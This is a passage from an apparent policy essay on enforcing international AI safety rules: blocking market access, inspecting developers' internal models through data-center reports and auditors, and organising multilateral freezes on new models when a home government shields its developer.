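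Individuals could still connect to a server abroad. Thomas accepts this but argues that businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk. That seems right for accidents, such as an agent that deletes a company's records. It is less reassuring about deliberate attacks, since a hacker would take the trouble to get around a block. The rule would also be harder for a small country to copy. If Kenya banned an uncertified model, a cloud company without staff or assets there might ignore the order.

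### Models that stay inside the company

If a developer uses its best model only for its own research, a market access condition has no sale to block. Thomas's plan covers such models too, and Trager and colleagues' rules for data centers would give the authorities another source of information. If a data center reported a huge training run and the developer had declared no new model, inspectors would know to ask about that run. But a developer that owned its data center could lie in both reports, so inspectors would also need power records, chip registers or help from employees.

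Foreign governments have much less power over the developer, but they could use its public products as leverage. For example, the EU could amend its rules to let a company sell its current model in Europe only if an approved auditor confirmed that its unreleased models had undergone the agreed tests. The auditor would not need to reveal how those models worked. The company might comply to keep its European customers, unless it valued secrecy more or its own government told it to refuse.

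### A state that protects its champion

Suppose the EU finds that an American developer has hidden a failed test, and the White House orders the company not to hand over the records. Or suppose a Chinese developer, backed by Beijing, refuses a retest. The earlier calculation no longer holds, because the home government can lower the chance of detection, compensate the company for a fine or threaten tariffs on the country that imposed it. A penalty then has to affect the government's own interests.

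For enforcement, the FAA's freeze on new flights is a better precedent than a complete ban. Countries in the agreement could let the developer keep selling the models they had already approved, but refuse new models from it and from other companies in the same country until that country's government cooperated. Hospitals that relied on the approved models could keep using them. Companies that had done nothing wrong would lobby their government to end the dispute, just as a careful airline has reason to complain when its country's poor supervision limits its flights.

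The freeze would do more harm to the countries imposing it with every new model they refused, particularly if attackers elsewhere could use those models and the countries' own cyber defenders could not. A small country could not keep it up alone for long. The EU, Japan, Britain and Canada might be able to sustain it together if they had agreed beforehand on what would trigger it and had another supplier. They would find it easier to stay united against a Chinese developer than an American one, since most of these countries depend on American models and some depend on American soldiers.
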